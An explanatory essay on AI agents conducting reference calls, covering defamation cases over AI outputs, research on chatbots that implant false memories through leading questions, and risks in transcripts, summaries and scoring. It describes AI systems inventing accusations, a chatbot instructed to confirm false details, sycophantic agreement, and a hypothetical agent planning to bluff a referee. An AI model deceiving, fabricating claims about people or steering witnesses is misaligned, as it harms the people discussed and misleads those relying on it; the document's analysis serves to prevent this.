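No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent defamed someone while questioning a third party. The existing cases are about text that AI systems showed users in response to what they typed.

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before trial.

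*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the judge's reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things. He found out within 90 minutes that the allegation was false. Walters also failed to show negligence or actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Walters's lawyers had objected to OpenAI's reliance on its warnings. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes them comparing the company to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits a story may not be true and then tells it anyway.

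Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case against Google. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe, wrongly, that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River, unlike some earlier claimants, doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses, including one customer's $150,000 contract. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked too late to move it, and did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

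The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued two companies over what their AI systems produced about him. He settled with Meta in August 2025 and then advised it on AI bias. That October he sued Google over 22 statements, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. According to Claims Journal (2026), he had been complaining since 2023, when Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, so it can proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

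In that ruling, Adams asked only whether Starbuck's claim could possibly succeed, which is the test Delaware courts apply at this stage. Adams did not have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the sake of its motion that it can. Adams also gave Starbuck the benefit of the doubt on some weak evidence. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, but a chatbot ordinarily has no record of other people's conversations, so it may have made up the number too.

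In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further and barred Google from repeating claims that two publishers ran fraud schemes. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because only Google controls the technology that produces them. They also held that labelling a summary as AI-generated does not make readers responsible for checking it. The decision is a preliminary injunction, and Google plans to appeal, according to Connor's report for the broadcaster DW.

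### What changes when the agent makes the call

Only Riehl saw ChatGPT's accusation against Walters, and he could check it before repeating it to anyone. But when an agent phones Lee, no one reviews what it will say, or can discard it, before Lee hears it.

Warnings will also offer less protection. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI pointed to its disclaimers and suggested that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can't really count as statements of fact. Riehl had seen those disclaimers and knew how ChatGPT behaved. Lee hasn't accepted any terms of use, and could know that the caller is an AI without knowing that its questions may contain invented facts. Lee would reasonably assume that a question about theft came from the nursery. The agent could open with "Some of what I say about Dana may be false", but a nursery shouldn't use an agent that needs that warning.

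Dana may also find it easier than Starbuck to prove that somebody heard the accusation. Starbuck will have to find people who read the statements about him, and his lawyer has acknowledged that identifying two people who approached him may be difficult. An agent's call log gives Lee's name and number and the time of the call. If Dana finds out about the call and the system recorded it, she may also be able to get the exact words.

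### Whether software can act with malice

The usual view is that only people can know that a statement is false or be reckless about it. According to Adams, a public figure who sues an organisation must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. In *Walters*, the judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to know that the particular output would probably be false. She refused to treat general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes as negligence, because doing so would make even a careful developer liable for every false output.

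Suppose the nursery's agent has Dana's resignation letter in its files but still tells Lee that she was sacked for theft, and the text the model generated while planning the call includes "the referee may say more if I claim we already know". A human caller who did this would be lying and would lose any privilege. The opposing argument is that if software can't have malice, a company could keep its privilege by having an agent make the same call, as long as none of its staff knew.

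This objection is serious, but it doesn't mean courts should look for malice in the model. The text a model generates before it acts is an unreliable guide to what produced the action, and damages can't punish or deter software. A court could instead ask what the people in charge did. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a New York University law clinic urged the judge in *Walters* to consider whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the false statement. A vendor would do badly under that test if it let its agent make up accusations that a simple check against Dana's file would have stopped.

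For Dana the issue matters mainly if the nursery claims privilege. She isn't a public figure, so in most American states negligence is enough, and in England she doesn't have to prove fault at all. But if the agent makes up the theft during an otherwise proper reference call, the nursery may argue that the call was privileged and that nobody acted with malice. She could reply that it was reckless to use an agent known to invent accusations, or that the privilege never covered a question with no basis. Neither argument is certain to succeed. In Europe she could use data protection law to have the false record corrected, which might be worth more to her than damages if she still wants the job.

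### Who is liable for the agent's words

Dana could sue the nursery, the vendor that runs the calls or the developer of the underlying model, but not the agent, because software is not a legal person. Her chances against each depend largely on where the accusation came from.

If the nursery wrote "Did Dana leave because of theft?" into the script, the nursery is the obvious defendant because it chose the words. The agent delivered them much as a letter would have. The vendor might also be liable because it helped deliver them, particularly if it reviewed the script. The developer had little to do with the question.

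If the nursery wrote only "find out why she left" and the agent made up the theft, agency law offers a comparison. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that a human agent has *implied authority* to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. That instruction covers asking Lee why Dana left, but hardly accusing Dana of a crime. A human agent who exceeds his authority can be personally liable, but software can't be, so the loss has to fall on someone else or on Dana.

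The nursery shouldn't expect to escape liability by saying it never authorised the accusation. Under American agency law, a principal can be liable for what a human agent says when listeners reasonably believe he speaks for the principal, and Lee's caller would have opened with the nursery's name. Riedl and Desai caution that software agents aren't equivalent to human ones, so courts may not apply this rule directly. But a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

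Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also places the final responsibility on the agent's owner, reasoning that each party in a chain chooses whether to accept what the previous one supplies. He is a theorist of computer systems and isn't describing the law. His argument fits the nursery poorly, because the nursery can't refuse a sentence that the agent makes up mid-call. The vendor is better placed to prevent this, since it can restrict what the agent may assert and test for invented accusations. The Munich judges' reasoning about control would also point towards the vendor, and perhaps the developer.

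A vendor has some defences. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that others provide. A vendor that only passes on Lee's recorded words could try to rely on it, although it doesn't clearly cover a phone call. The argument is much weaker for a summary that changes Lee's meaning, and weaker still for a question that the agent made up. English courts can generally hear a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement only if it isn't reasonably practicable to sue one of those. It is unclear who the author is when a model produces the words.

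The developer becomes a more realistic defendant if it knew of a specific problem and did nothing about it, which is why Starbuck's complaints to Google matter to his case. If referees had repeatedly told a developer that its model falsely reports that people were fired for theft, the developer could no longer claim to have known only that models sometimes make mistakes. The three companies can agree in their contracts who will bear the cost of a claim, but those contracts don't limit whom Dana may sue.

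The woman asking about her new partner has no recruiter or legal department to check her agent's questions. If she tells it to ask his friends whether he has ever hit anyone, she is responsible for the question. If the agent writes "We've heard he hit his last girlfriend", she may face a defamation claim over a sentence she never saw. His friends, unlike Lee, may have no way of knowing that it is false. She can prevent this by reading each message before the agent sends it, but she will then have no excuse for any defamatory message she approves.

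## How wording changes the answers, and how to ask without leading

The question "Did you know Dana was sacked for theft?" can harm Dana by what it tells Lee. It can also change what Lee says about her, and so can questions that aren't defamatory. If the agent asks "How often was Dana late?", Lee will probably remember some late mornings and report them, but he might never have mentioned timekeeping if the agent had asked what Dana was like at work.

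A *leading question* suggests its own answer or assumes an unproved fact. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five AI interviewers on 450 people, defines leading more broadly, as anything an interviewer says that suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or steers the participant. This definition suits a phone agent better because a remark made after an answer can be as leading as a question.

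### Five ways to lead Lee

"She was good with the children, wasn't she?" suggests an answer. Lee can disagree, but agreeing is quicker and more polite. The wording favours Dana, so a recruitment agency that earns a fee for placing her has a reason to prefer it.

"How did you deal with her temper?" assumes that Dana had a temper. If she didn't, Lee has to reject the question to answer truthfully. "What could Dana do better?" also assumes something, that she has a weakness, but this is true of everyone, and the question lets a loyal manager mention one without feeling disloyal.

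"Was she patient or short-tempered?" forces a choice. Dana may have been patient with toddlers and brisk with older children, or Lee may rarely have seen her with either. A reference doesn't need to force a choice, though surveys sometimes do because they have to fit everyone's answers into the same categories. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, mentions that these interviewers can ask again when someone answers "Liberal" and the options are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal".

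An agent shouldn't repeat a question that Lee has already answered. If Lee says that Dana never lost her temper and the agent asks "Are you sure she never snapped at a child?", Lee may conclude that the first answer was wrong. Psychologists use this pressure to measure how suggestible someone is. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an examiner reads out a story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them about things the story didn't include. The examiner then says that the person has made mistakes and asks all 20 again. People score as more suggestible if they accept the false details the first time or change their answers the second time.

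An agent leads the person it is questioning when it praises some answers more than others. If it says "Thank you, that's really useful" after a criticism and "OK" after a compliment, it shows Lee that criticism is more welcome. As the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them".

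### The original experiments

In 1974 Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other guessed about 41 miles an hour on average, while those who heard "contacted" guessed about 32. In a second experiment, the researchers asked students a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There hadn't, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

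The following year Loftus tested the effect of a false presupposition. She asked some students how fast a car was going when it passed a barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later 17% of them said they had seen one, compared with 3% of students whose question had not mentioned a barn.

Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect* and have reproduced it many times. One explanation is that people remember a detail but forget where it came from, so they mistake something in the question for something they saw. Lee could make the same mistake about a detail the agent mentioned.

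### An AI interviewer that confirmed false answers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, ran an early test of the effect with a generative chatbot (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery and randomly assigned 50 to each of four conditions.

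One group answered no questions at this stage. Another filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

The fourth group got the questions from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, speculated that the camera had filmed the robbers' vehicle and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. That participant later reported seeing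 the tattoo.

After a short break, everyone took a memory test that included the five false details. All but six people, who dropped out, took it again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five details that people in each group accepted.

| Condition | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
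| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The fixed-script chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so putting misleading questions into a chat had little effect by itself. Commenting on the answers had a larger effect. An agent that reads out a badly worded script may therefore do about as much damage as a paper questionnaire with the same questions, and may do more if it also praises Lee for agreeing with the script.

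Chan and colleagues told the chatbot to mislead people, so their experiment can't show how often a chatbot would do so unprompted. The gap between the first and last groups also shrank over the week, because the first group's false memories nearly doubled. That group first encountered the false details in the memory test, so the test may have caused some of those memories.

The commenting chatbot also made people more confident in their false memories. Their confidence averaged 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.48 in the group that had answered no questions, and it was still higher a week later. Their confidence in accurate memories was no different. A recruiter therefore shouldn't treat an answer as reliable just because Lee sounds sure.

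The AI in this experiment misled many participants even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Lee might still pay less attention to a machine's mistakes than to a person's, as one of the interviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study expected.

### False details in a chat, and newer models

Several of the same researchers then tried a subtler method in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). After 180 people read an article, some read an AI-written summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. Half the summaries and half the chatbots slipped in false details. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that the model was GPT-4o, that each of the five groups had 36 people, and that the articles covered Thai elections, drug development and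 shoplifting in Britain.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. According to Hedrih, the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control condition, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot also made people less confident in what they recalled, whereas the police chatbot made people more confident in their false memories. The later study is less like a reference call than the robbery film study, because it tested memory for an article immediately after the conversation.

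Nobody seems to have repeated the robbery interview with a newer model. The MIT Media Lab, where most of these researchers work, lists one more false-memory study, but it concerns edited images and videos. The closest larger test is *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In its four experiments, 3,996 American adults each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The last experiment used four newer models from different developers, but it measured beliefs rather than memories, and the researchers had told the models to argue a case. These studies don't show whether newer models would mislead people more effectively or be better at refusing to confirm something false.

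### Evidence that software can interview well

A chatbot can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave a first account to a human interviewer and another third to a chatbot called ChatCharlie, which asked fixed questions. The rest gave no account. When a human interviewed everyone a week later, the ChatCharlie group correctly recalled about 57 of 111 details, the group first interviewed by a human recalled about 52, and the group that had given no first account recalled 38.

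The benefit seems to come from recalling the event early, because the group questioned by a human gained nearly as much. Nobody can question Lee within ten minutes of Dana's time at the old job, so Lee won't get that benefit. But the experiment shows that a carefully scripted chatbot can question people without making their memories worse.

Follow-up questions can help as well. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, showed 127 people a film of a man sexually harassing a colleague and compared four ways of collecting their accounts. The first was a single open question. A questionnaire and a basic chatbot added the same set of general follow-ups. The fourth, a more advanced chatbot, asked about words from each person's answers, for instance, "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

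People who used the advanced chatbot gave about four correct descriptive details on average, twice as many as those who used the questionnaire or the basic chatbot. They made about 1.5 mistakes each, compared with 2.4 for the questionnaire and 1.2 for the single open question. The company All Turtles paid for the study on behalf of Spot, a reporting chatbot that one of the researchers had helped create. The advanced chatbot predates today's language models. It put people's own words into a fixed kind of question, so its questions were unlikely to include invented details.

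Modern models can write any follow-up question, but they don't reliably write open ones. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 78 children aged six to eight watch a short film of an adult and a child together. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for about half of the children, and untrained students questioned the rest. Both were told to try to always use open questions. ChatGPT asked only one open question in all its interviews, and 63% of its questions were closed, meaning they asked for a yes or no or offered a choice. The students did little better, with 58% closed questions.

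However, ChatGPT asked only about 11 questions per child, compared with the students' 23, and the children gave both about the same number of distinct correct details. In a follow-up, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), a language model also got more correct details per question than trained interviewers did. But it used fewer open prompts, and its questions led to more errors about central details.

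Adults seem willing to talk to AI interviewers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) notes that recent ones get answers comparable to those in human-led interviews, at much lower cost. But it adds that researchers have mostly judged automated interviews by the answers they produce. Lee's answer can be rich and detailed even if the question suggested it.

### How an agent starts to lead without being told to

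The recruiter can pass a suspicion on to Lee through the agent's instructions. If the recruiter writes "We've heard she's unreliable, please check", an agent following this instruction may well ask, "Were there problems with her reliability?" Human interviewers also ask about what they expect to find and interpret unclear answers to fit it, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. If an agent asks three referees the same loaded question, their answers will tend to agree, and the recruiter may mistake this for independent confirmation.

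An agent can also lead by accident when it draws on earlier answers. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that takes notes on each answer, condenses them when it finishes a topic and uses them to plan later questions. Suppose Lee tells such an agent that Dana "seemed tired some mornings", and the agent's note reads "low energy at work". Later it asks, "How did her low energy affect the children?" Lee never said that Dana had low energy or that it affected anyone.

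SparkMe scores a possible interview with the formula *U = αC − βL + γE*. *C* measures how well the answers cover the planned topics, *E* measures how well they cover relevant topics that the respondent raised unexpectedly, and *L* measures the burden of the questions on the respondent. The system's user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The formula does not penalise leading questions, although Anugraha and colleagues say that developers could add terms for matters such as clarity and ethics. It was designed for research interviews, in which people talk about their own work and an unexpected topic is often the most valuable part, but in a reference call the unexpected topic may be a private matter such as Dana's divorce.

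Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which is called *sycophancy*. If Lee complains about Dana, an agreeable agent may answer "That must have been frustrating", which implies that the complaint was reasonable and encourages another. The agent might respond just as warmly to praise, and then Lee's first remark would set the tone for the whole call.

An agent may also stick to something it has said itself. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses conversations in which people and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs. The chatbot's own earlier statements influenced what it said later for longer than the person's messages did. Those conversations were far stranger than a reference call, but the finding suggests that if the agent has once mentioned "her attendance problem", it may return to the subject even after Lee corrects it.

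One safeguard is not to tell the agent making the call what the recruiter suspects. Police forces do something similar when an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect runs an identity parade. The nursery can write questions that cover reliability for every applicant and give the agent only those. The drawback is that the agent won't notice if Lee hints at what worried the recruiter, but the recruiter can notice it later in the transcript.

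Another option is to have a person check the follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting interviewers approve, hold or skip each question an AI proposes. This would probably catch most leading questions, but a recruiter would have to listen to every call, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

### Why opinions about a person are different

The people in these experiments saw a stranger for a minute or two, and the researchers could check their answers against a film. Lee is being asked whether Dana was "reliable", which no film can show, but Lee worked with her for years. That familiarity should protect Lee to some extent, since a few loaded questions are unlikely to convince a manager that a kind colleague was cruel.

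But an opinion can shift without any change in memory. Lee may correctly remember that Dana was late six times in her last spring. Whether this made her unreliable depends on what Lee compares it with, and asking about "problems with her reliability" encourages a harsh comparison. Nobody can prove that Lee's harsher verdict is wrong, as they could with a false memory of a barn.

Battista and colleagues tested judgements as well as memory. They showed 184 students a film in which a professor accidentally touched a student on the hand or shoulder. The next day, half read a report that the professor was under investigation for sexual harassment, and the other half a neutral report about the professor's work. Those who had read about the investigation made more errors when they described the film. They also judged the touch more inappropriate and more severe, and recommended a harsher punishment.

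The changes were modest. When the professor was a man, the average rating for inappropriateness rose from 7.9 to 8.2 out of 10 after the report about harassment, and fell from 7.1 to 6.4 after the neutral one. The report did not affect how intentional people thought the touch was. The harassment report was also an outright allegation, which is stronger than most leading questions. People can reasonably judge an ambiguous touch more harshly once they hear that others have complained, if the complaints are real. An agent that hints at complaints nobody made gives Lee a false reason to judge more harshly.

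*False Accusations in an Investigative Context* reports an experiment closer to Dana's situation, because a job was at stake. In it, 129 people met a laboratory assistant. As Battista and colleagues describe it, the assistant took body measurements and behaved professionally, but a supposed supervisor then phoned to say there had been complaints. An interviewer questioned each participant twice and suggested that the assistant had behaved inappropriately. By the researchers' measure, only 17% of the participants were suggestible, yet 39% agreed to sign a complaint that would supposedly get the assistant fired.

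So most of the people who signed had not been especially ready to accept the interviewer's suggestions. They may have signed to be helpful, or because they trusted the supervisor. Lee could similarly harm Dana without misremembering anything, by going along with an agent that seems to know more.

None of these studies had an AI question people about someone they had known for years. We can reasonably expect leading questions to affect Lee's answers, but we can't assume they will affect 36% of them.

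### Starting open and becoming specific

Investigative interviewers, such as police officers who question witnesses, start with broad questions and narrow them gradually. The interviews in Dando and Adam's experiment followed a typical British order, in which the interviewer explained the purpose, gave instructions for remembering, let the witness speak freely, asked about particular points and then closed the interview.

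A reference call can follow the same order. After Lee agrees to talk, the agent sets some ground rules. Minhas and colleagues used four from British police interviews: never guess, report everything, say if you don't remember and say if you don't understand the question. "Report everything" is a bad rule for a reference, because it invites gossip and medical details. The agent could say instead:

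> "Please tell me only what you remember about her work. If you don't know something or would rather not answer, just say so."

The agent then invites Lee to describe Dana's work in general and waits. People find waiting hard, and Minhas and colleagues cite research in which interviewers interrupted after only two to ten seconds on average. Software doesn't get impatient, but a voice agent may mistake a thoughtful pause for the end of an answer, so its developer should allow long silences at this stage.

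Next, the agent asks Lee to expand on something he or she has already said: "You said she was good in a crisis. Can you tell me more about that?" After that, it asks about details Lee has left out, preferably with words like "what", "when" and "how". Yes-or-no questions come last. If the agent began with them, Lee would learn what the nursery was worried about and might tailor the general description to fit.

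This order has a drawback, because a busy manager may answer the broad question with only "She was fine". According to Sun and colleagues, some experienced interviewers of children defend even leading questions when an interview is going badly. A nursery has a similar worry, since missing a danger to children is worse than asking an awkward question. But it can ask directly without leading, for example "Did anything about the way she treated children ever worry you?" The subject is clear, and the manager can say "no" as easily as "yes".

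Open questions don't guarantee accuracy either. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, open questions and questions with words like "what" or "when" produced more correct details per question than other types, but also more wrong ones. About one detail in ten was wrong in both groups. The better questions mainly drew out more information, which in Lee's case might include context that makes six late mornings look less serious.

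### Rewriting a biased script

Suppose a recruiter at the nursery has heard that Dana was unreliable and bad-tempered, and writes six questions for the agent to ask Lee. The table gives a neutral version of each.

| Biased question | Fault | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Dana worked for you for three years, didn't she?" | Suggests the answer | "When did Dana work for you, and what was her job?" |
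| 2. "How often was she late?" | Presupposes that she was late | "What was her timekeeping like?" |
| 3. "Was she patient with the children or short-tempered?" | Forces a choice | "What was she like with the children?" |
| 4. "But she must have lost her temper sometimes?" | Repeats question 3 and suggests a different answer | "Did anything about the way she treated children ever worry you?" |
| 5. "Thanks, that fits what we've heard. How else did she let you down?" | Praises a criticism and presupposes that she let Lee down | "Thank you. What happened when you gave her something to do on her own?" |
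| 6. "So you wouldn't employ her again, would you?" | Suggests the answer | "Would you employ her again? Why, or why not?" |

If Lee just says yes to the first question, the nursery doesn't learn whether Dana gave the right dates. Asking Lee to supply the dates lets the nursery compare them with the ones Dana gave.

The second shows most clearly how a biased question can lose information. If the recruiter asks "How often was she late?", Lee might answer "Most weeks, towards the end." If the recruiter asks "What was her timekeeping like?", Lee might say that it was excellent for two years and slipped in her last spring. Both answers are true, but the second answer gives the recruiter a reason to ask Dana what happened that spring.

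The rewritten fourth question still needs only a yes or no. The nursery should ask it about every applicant, in the same words, and accept the first answer. The agent can ask what happened if Lee says yes, and moves on if Lee says no.

The original fifth question also tells Lee that somebody else has complained about Dana, which could be defamatory if the complaint was false. Removing the praise solves only part of the problem if the agent can still improvise replies elsewhere in the call. The agent should say "Thank you" in the same way after every answer, whether it is favorable to Dana or not.

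The script still needs a broad question near the beginning and a chance for Lee to add something at the end. After question 1, the agent can ask "Could you tell me about her work in general?" After question 6, it can ask "Is there anything else the nursery should know about how reliable she was or how she worked with children?" Naming those two subjects keeps Lee to what the nursery told Dana it would ask about. The script now has the eight questions the agent promised at the start of the call.

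The agent might limit its follow-ups to "You mentioned that… Can you tell me more?", "When was that?" and "Can you give me an example?" These are hard to turn into leading questions as long as the agent quotes Lee exactly. But the choice of what to follow up can still bias the result. An agent that follows up only worrying answers will collect much more detail about faults than strengths. If Lee says that Dana was "wonderful with the babies", the agent should ask for an example of that too.

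## Recording, checking and passing on what people said

Suppose the nursery's agent asks what Dana's timekeeping was like, and Lee replies:

> "Excellent for the first two years. In her last spring she was late, maybe six times. She seemed to have lost interest, but I never asked her about it."

The recruiter may never see these words. Software transcribes the audio and summarizes the transcript. It may then draw a conclusion and give Dana a score, so Lee's answer could end up as "Reliability: 2 out of 5".

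### From Lee's words to a score

Speech recognition can drop a word, and "I never asked her about it" means something different without "never". It can also add words. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, a widely used transcription system from OpenAI, had added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said in about 1% of the recordings they tested. About 38% of these additions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence. Whisper added more when speakers paused for longer, which is a problem because a good interviewer lets Lee pause. Transcripts are also less accurate for some referees than for others. In 2020 Koenecke's team had found that systems from five large companies got about 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Speech recognition has improved since both studies.

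The best figures on summaries of conversations come from medicine, where software turns consultations into notes. In a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked 450 such notes against the transcripts. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes were invented, and the clinicians considered 44% of those serious. If errors occur independently at that 1.5% rate, about one in seven ten-sentence summaries would contain an invented sentence. The notes also left out about 3.5% of what was in the transcripts.

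A summary can also mislead without inventing anything, by making a limited claim sound general. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models' summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly. In the same way, a summary of a reference call could turn "She was late maybe six times in her last spring" into "She was often late". Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and neither covered reference calls, so a vendor needs to measure its own system's error rate.

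The next step is harder to check. Lee guessed that Dana had lost interest. If the agent writes "Dana lost interest in her job" in the summary, it presents the guess as a fact, and the recruiter may conclude that she lacks commitment. Comparing the summary with the recording would reveal little wrong, since Lee did say something like it. An agent could also add its own guess. If Lee mentioned that Dana was always late on the same weekday, the agent might infer that she was having medical treatment. The inference would be right, but the agent would have put health information in her file that nobody had supplied.

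A score hides all of this, because two out of five could mean six late mornings after two excellent years or three years of constant lateness. By the time a nursery calls referees, it usually has only a few applicants left, so the recruiter can read a sentence about each. Scores are more useful for comparing fifty applicants. If the nursery wants them anyway, somebody should assign them from the referee's exact words, using written criteria.

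The software can link every sentence of the summary to the matching moment in the recording. It can also email the summary to Lee, who would notice a missing "never". But Lee can't correct the guess about Dana's motives, because Lee still believes it.

### How well people judge each other

Even if the agent records Lee's answer perfectly, Lee's judgement may be wrong. Psychologists test references by correlating them with how well people later do in the job. A correlation of 0 means the reference predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Pajo (1996) combined the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.15, which rose to 0.32 after statistical corrections. Such corrections typically allow for unreliable measurements and the lack of performance data on rejected applicants.

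Suppose the nursery has two applicants and picks the one with the better reference. If references and performance both follow a bell curve, its chance of picking the better worker is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the two. That gives 55% for a correlation of 0.15 and 60% for 0.32, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because performance ratings are unreliable. When two supervisors rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.65. The higher figure may be too high. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often over-corrected their estimates for other hiring methods, but according to ScienceForWork, Sackett's team had too little information to re-estimate reference checks.

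Pajo also found that much of the variation between studies depended on how structured and well constructed the reference reports were, which gives some support for asking every referee the same questions. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), recommends structured calls of about 20 minutes with at least three people, near the end of the selection process.

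We can learn little about rare dangers from these averages. A reference that barely helps to rank two good applicants could still reveal that one of them left a toddler alone in a park. A nursery therefore has reason to call referees even if their ratings predict ordinary performance poorly, but it shouldn't reject Dana because her rating is half a point below someone else's.

How much Lee can know about Dana also depends on their relationship. For *An other perspective on personality*, a review of studies on how people rate others' personalities, Connelly and Ones (2010) had two raters judge what different kinds of acquaintance usually know. The raters judged that supervisors see a person often but that the person confides in them very little. So Lee, as a supervisor, is a good source on how often Dana was late but a poor one on why.

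Some traits are also easier to judge than others. Connelly and Ones note that people rate extraversion most accurately because it is easy to see and carries little moral weight. Raters agree less about agreeableness, which includes the patience and kindness that matter most in a nursery. An account of what Dana did when a child bit her would be more useful than Lee's rating of her patience.

*A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* compared ratings of 97 people by 291 others and found that even acquaintances who knew someone only outside work predicted that person's job performance better than the person's own ratings did. This doesn't justify calling Dana's friends, who may know much more about her private life than the nursery needs to know.

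### The rule about a second source

When a consumer reporting agency interviews someone who knows the subject of a report, the U.S. Code bars it from including adverse information from the interview unless one of two conditions is met. Either the agency must have followed reasonable procedures to confirm the information with another source that has "independent and direct knowledge" of it, or the person interviewed must have been the best possible source.

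The Act doesn't define the best possible source, so the agency has to consider each claim separately. Lee managed Dana and saw her arrive late, so Lee may well be the best person to ask about her lateness. The deputy who approved the late starts is a better source on whether Dana had permission. If Lee says that Dana stole from the petty cash but only heard this from the bookkeeper, the agency should ask the bookkeeper.

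The first condition requires reasonable procedures *to obtain* confirmation, so an agency might argue that ringing the deputy twice and getting no answer is enough. A court might disagree, because the agency must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Leaving out the unconfirmed claim would be safer and fairer.

Some remarks need further checks. If Lee mentions that Dana has a criminal conviction, the agency generally has to verify the public record within the 30 days before it supplies the report. Praise needs no second source, so a false compliment can end up in the report on one person's word.

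A recruiter who calls Lee personally, or the woman asking about her new partner, could follow the same rule voluntarily. Its main drawback is that another person learns about the inquiry, which can hurt Dana more than an unconfirmed remark about lateness would. For a minor point, the nursery can ask Dana for her side without asking anyone else.

### Why two friends can be one source

Suppose two friends of the new partner each tell the user's agent that he smashed up his last flat, but both heard the story from the same former flatmate, who still owes him money. The agent has heard one person's story twice and has not spoken to anyone who saw it happen. Intelligence analysts call this *circular reporting*.

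A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there was a 5% chance that he smashed up the flat before anyone spoke, and that people are four times as likely to tell such a story if it is true as if it is false. One friend's account raises the chance to about 17%. A second friend who saw the damage independently would raise it to about 46%. If the second friend is only repeating the flatmate, the chance stays at about 17%, even if ten friends repeat the same story. The starting numbers are made up, but whatever they are, an agent that counts each retelling as separate evidence will become far too confident.

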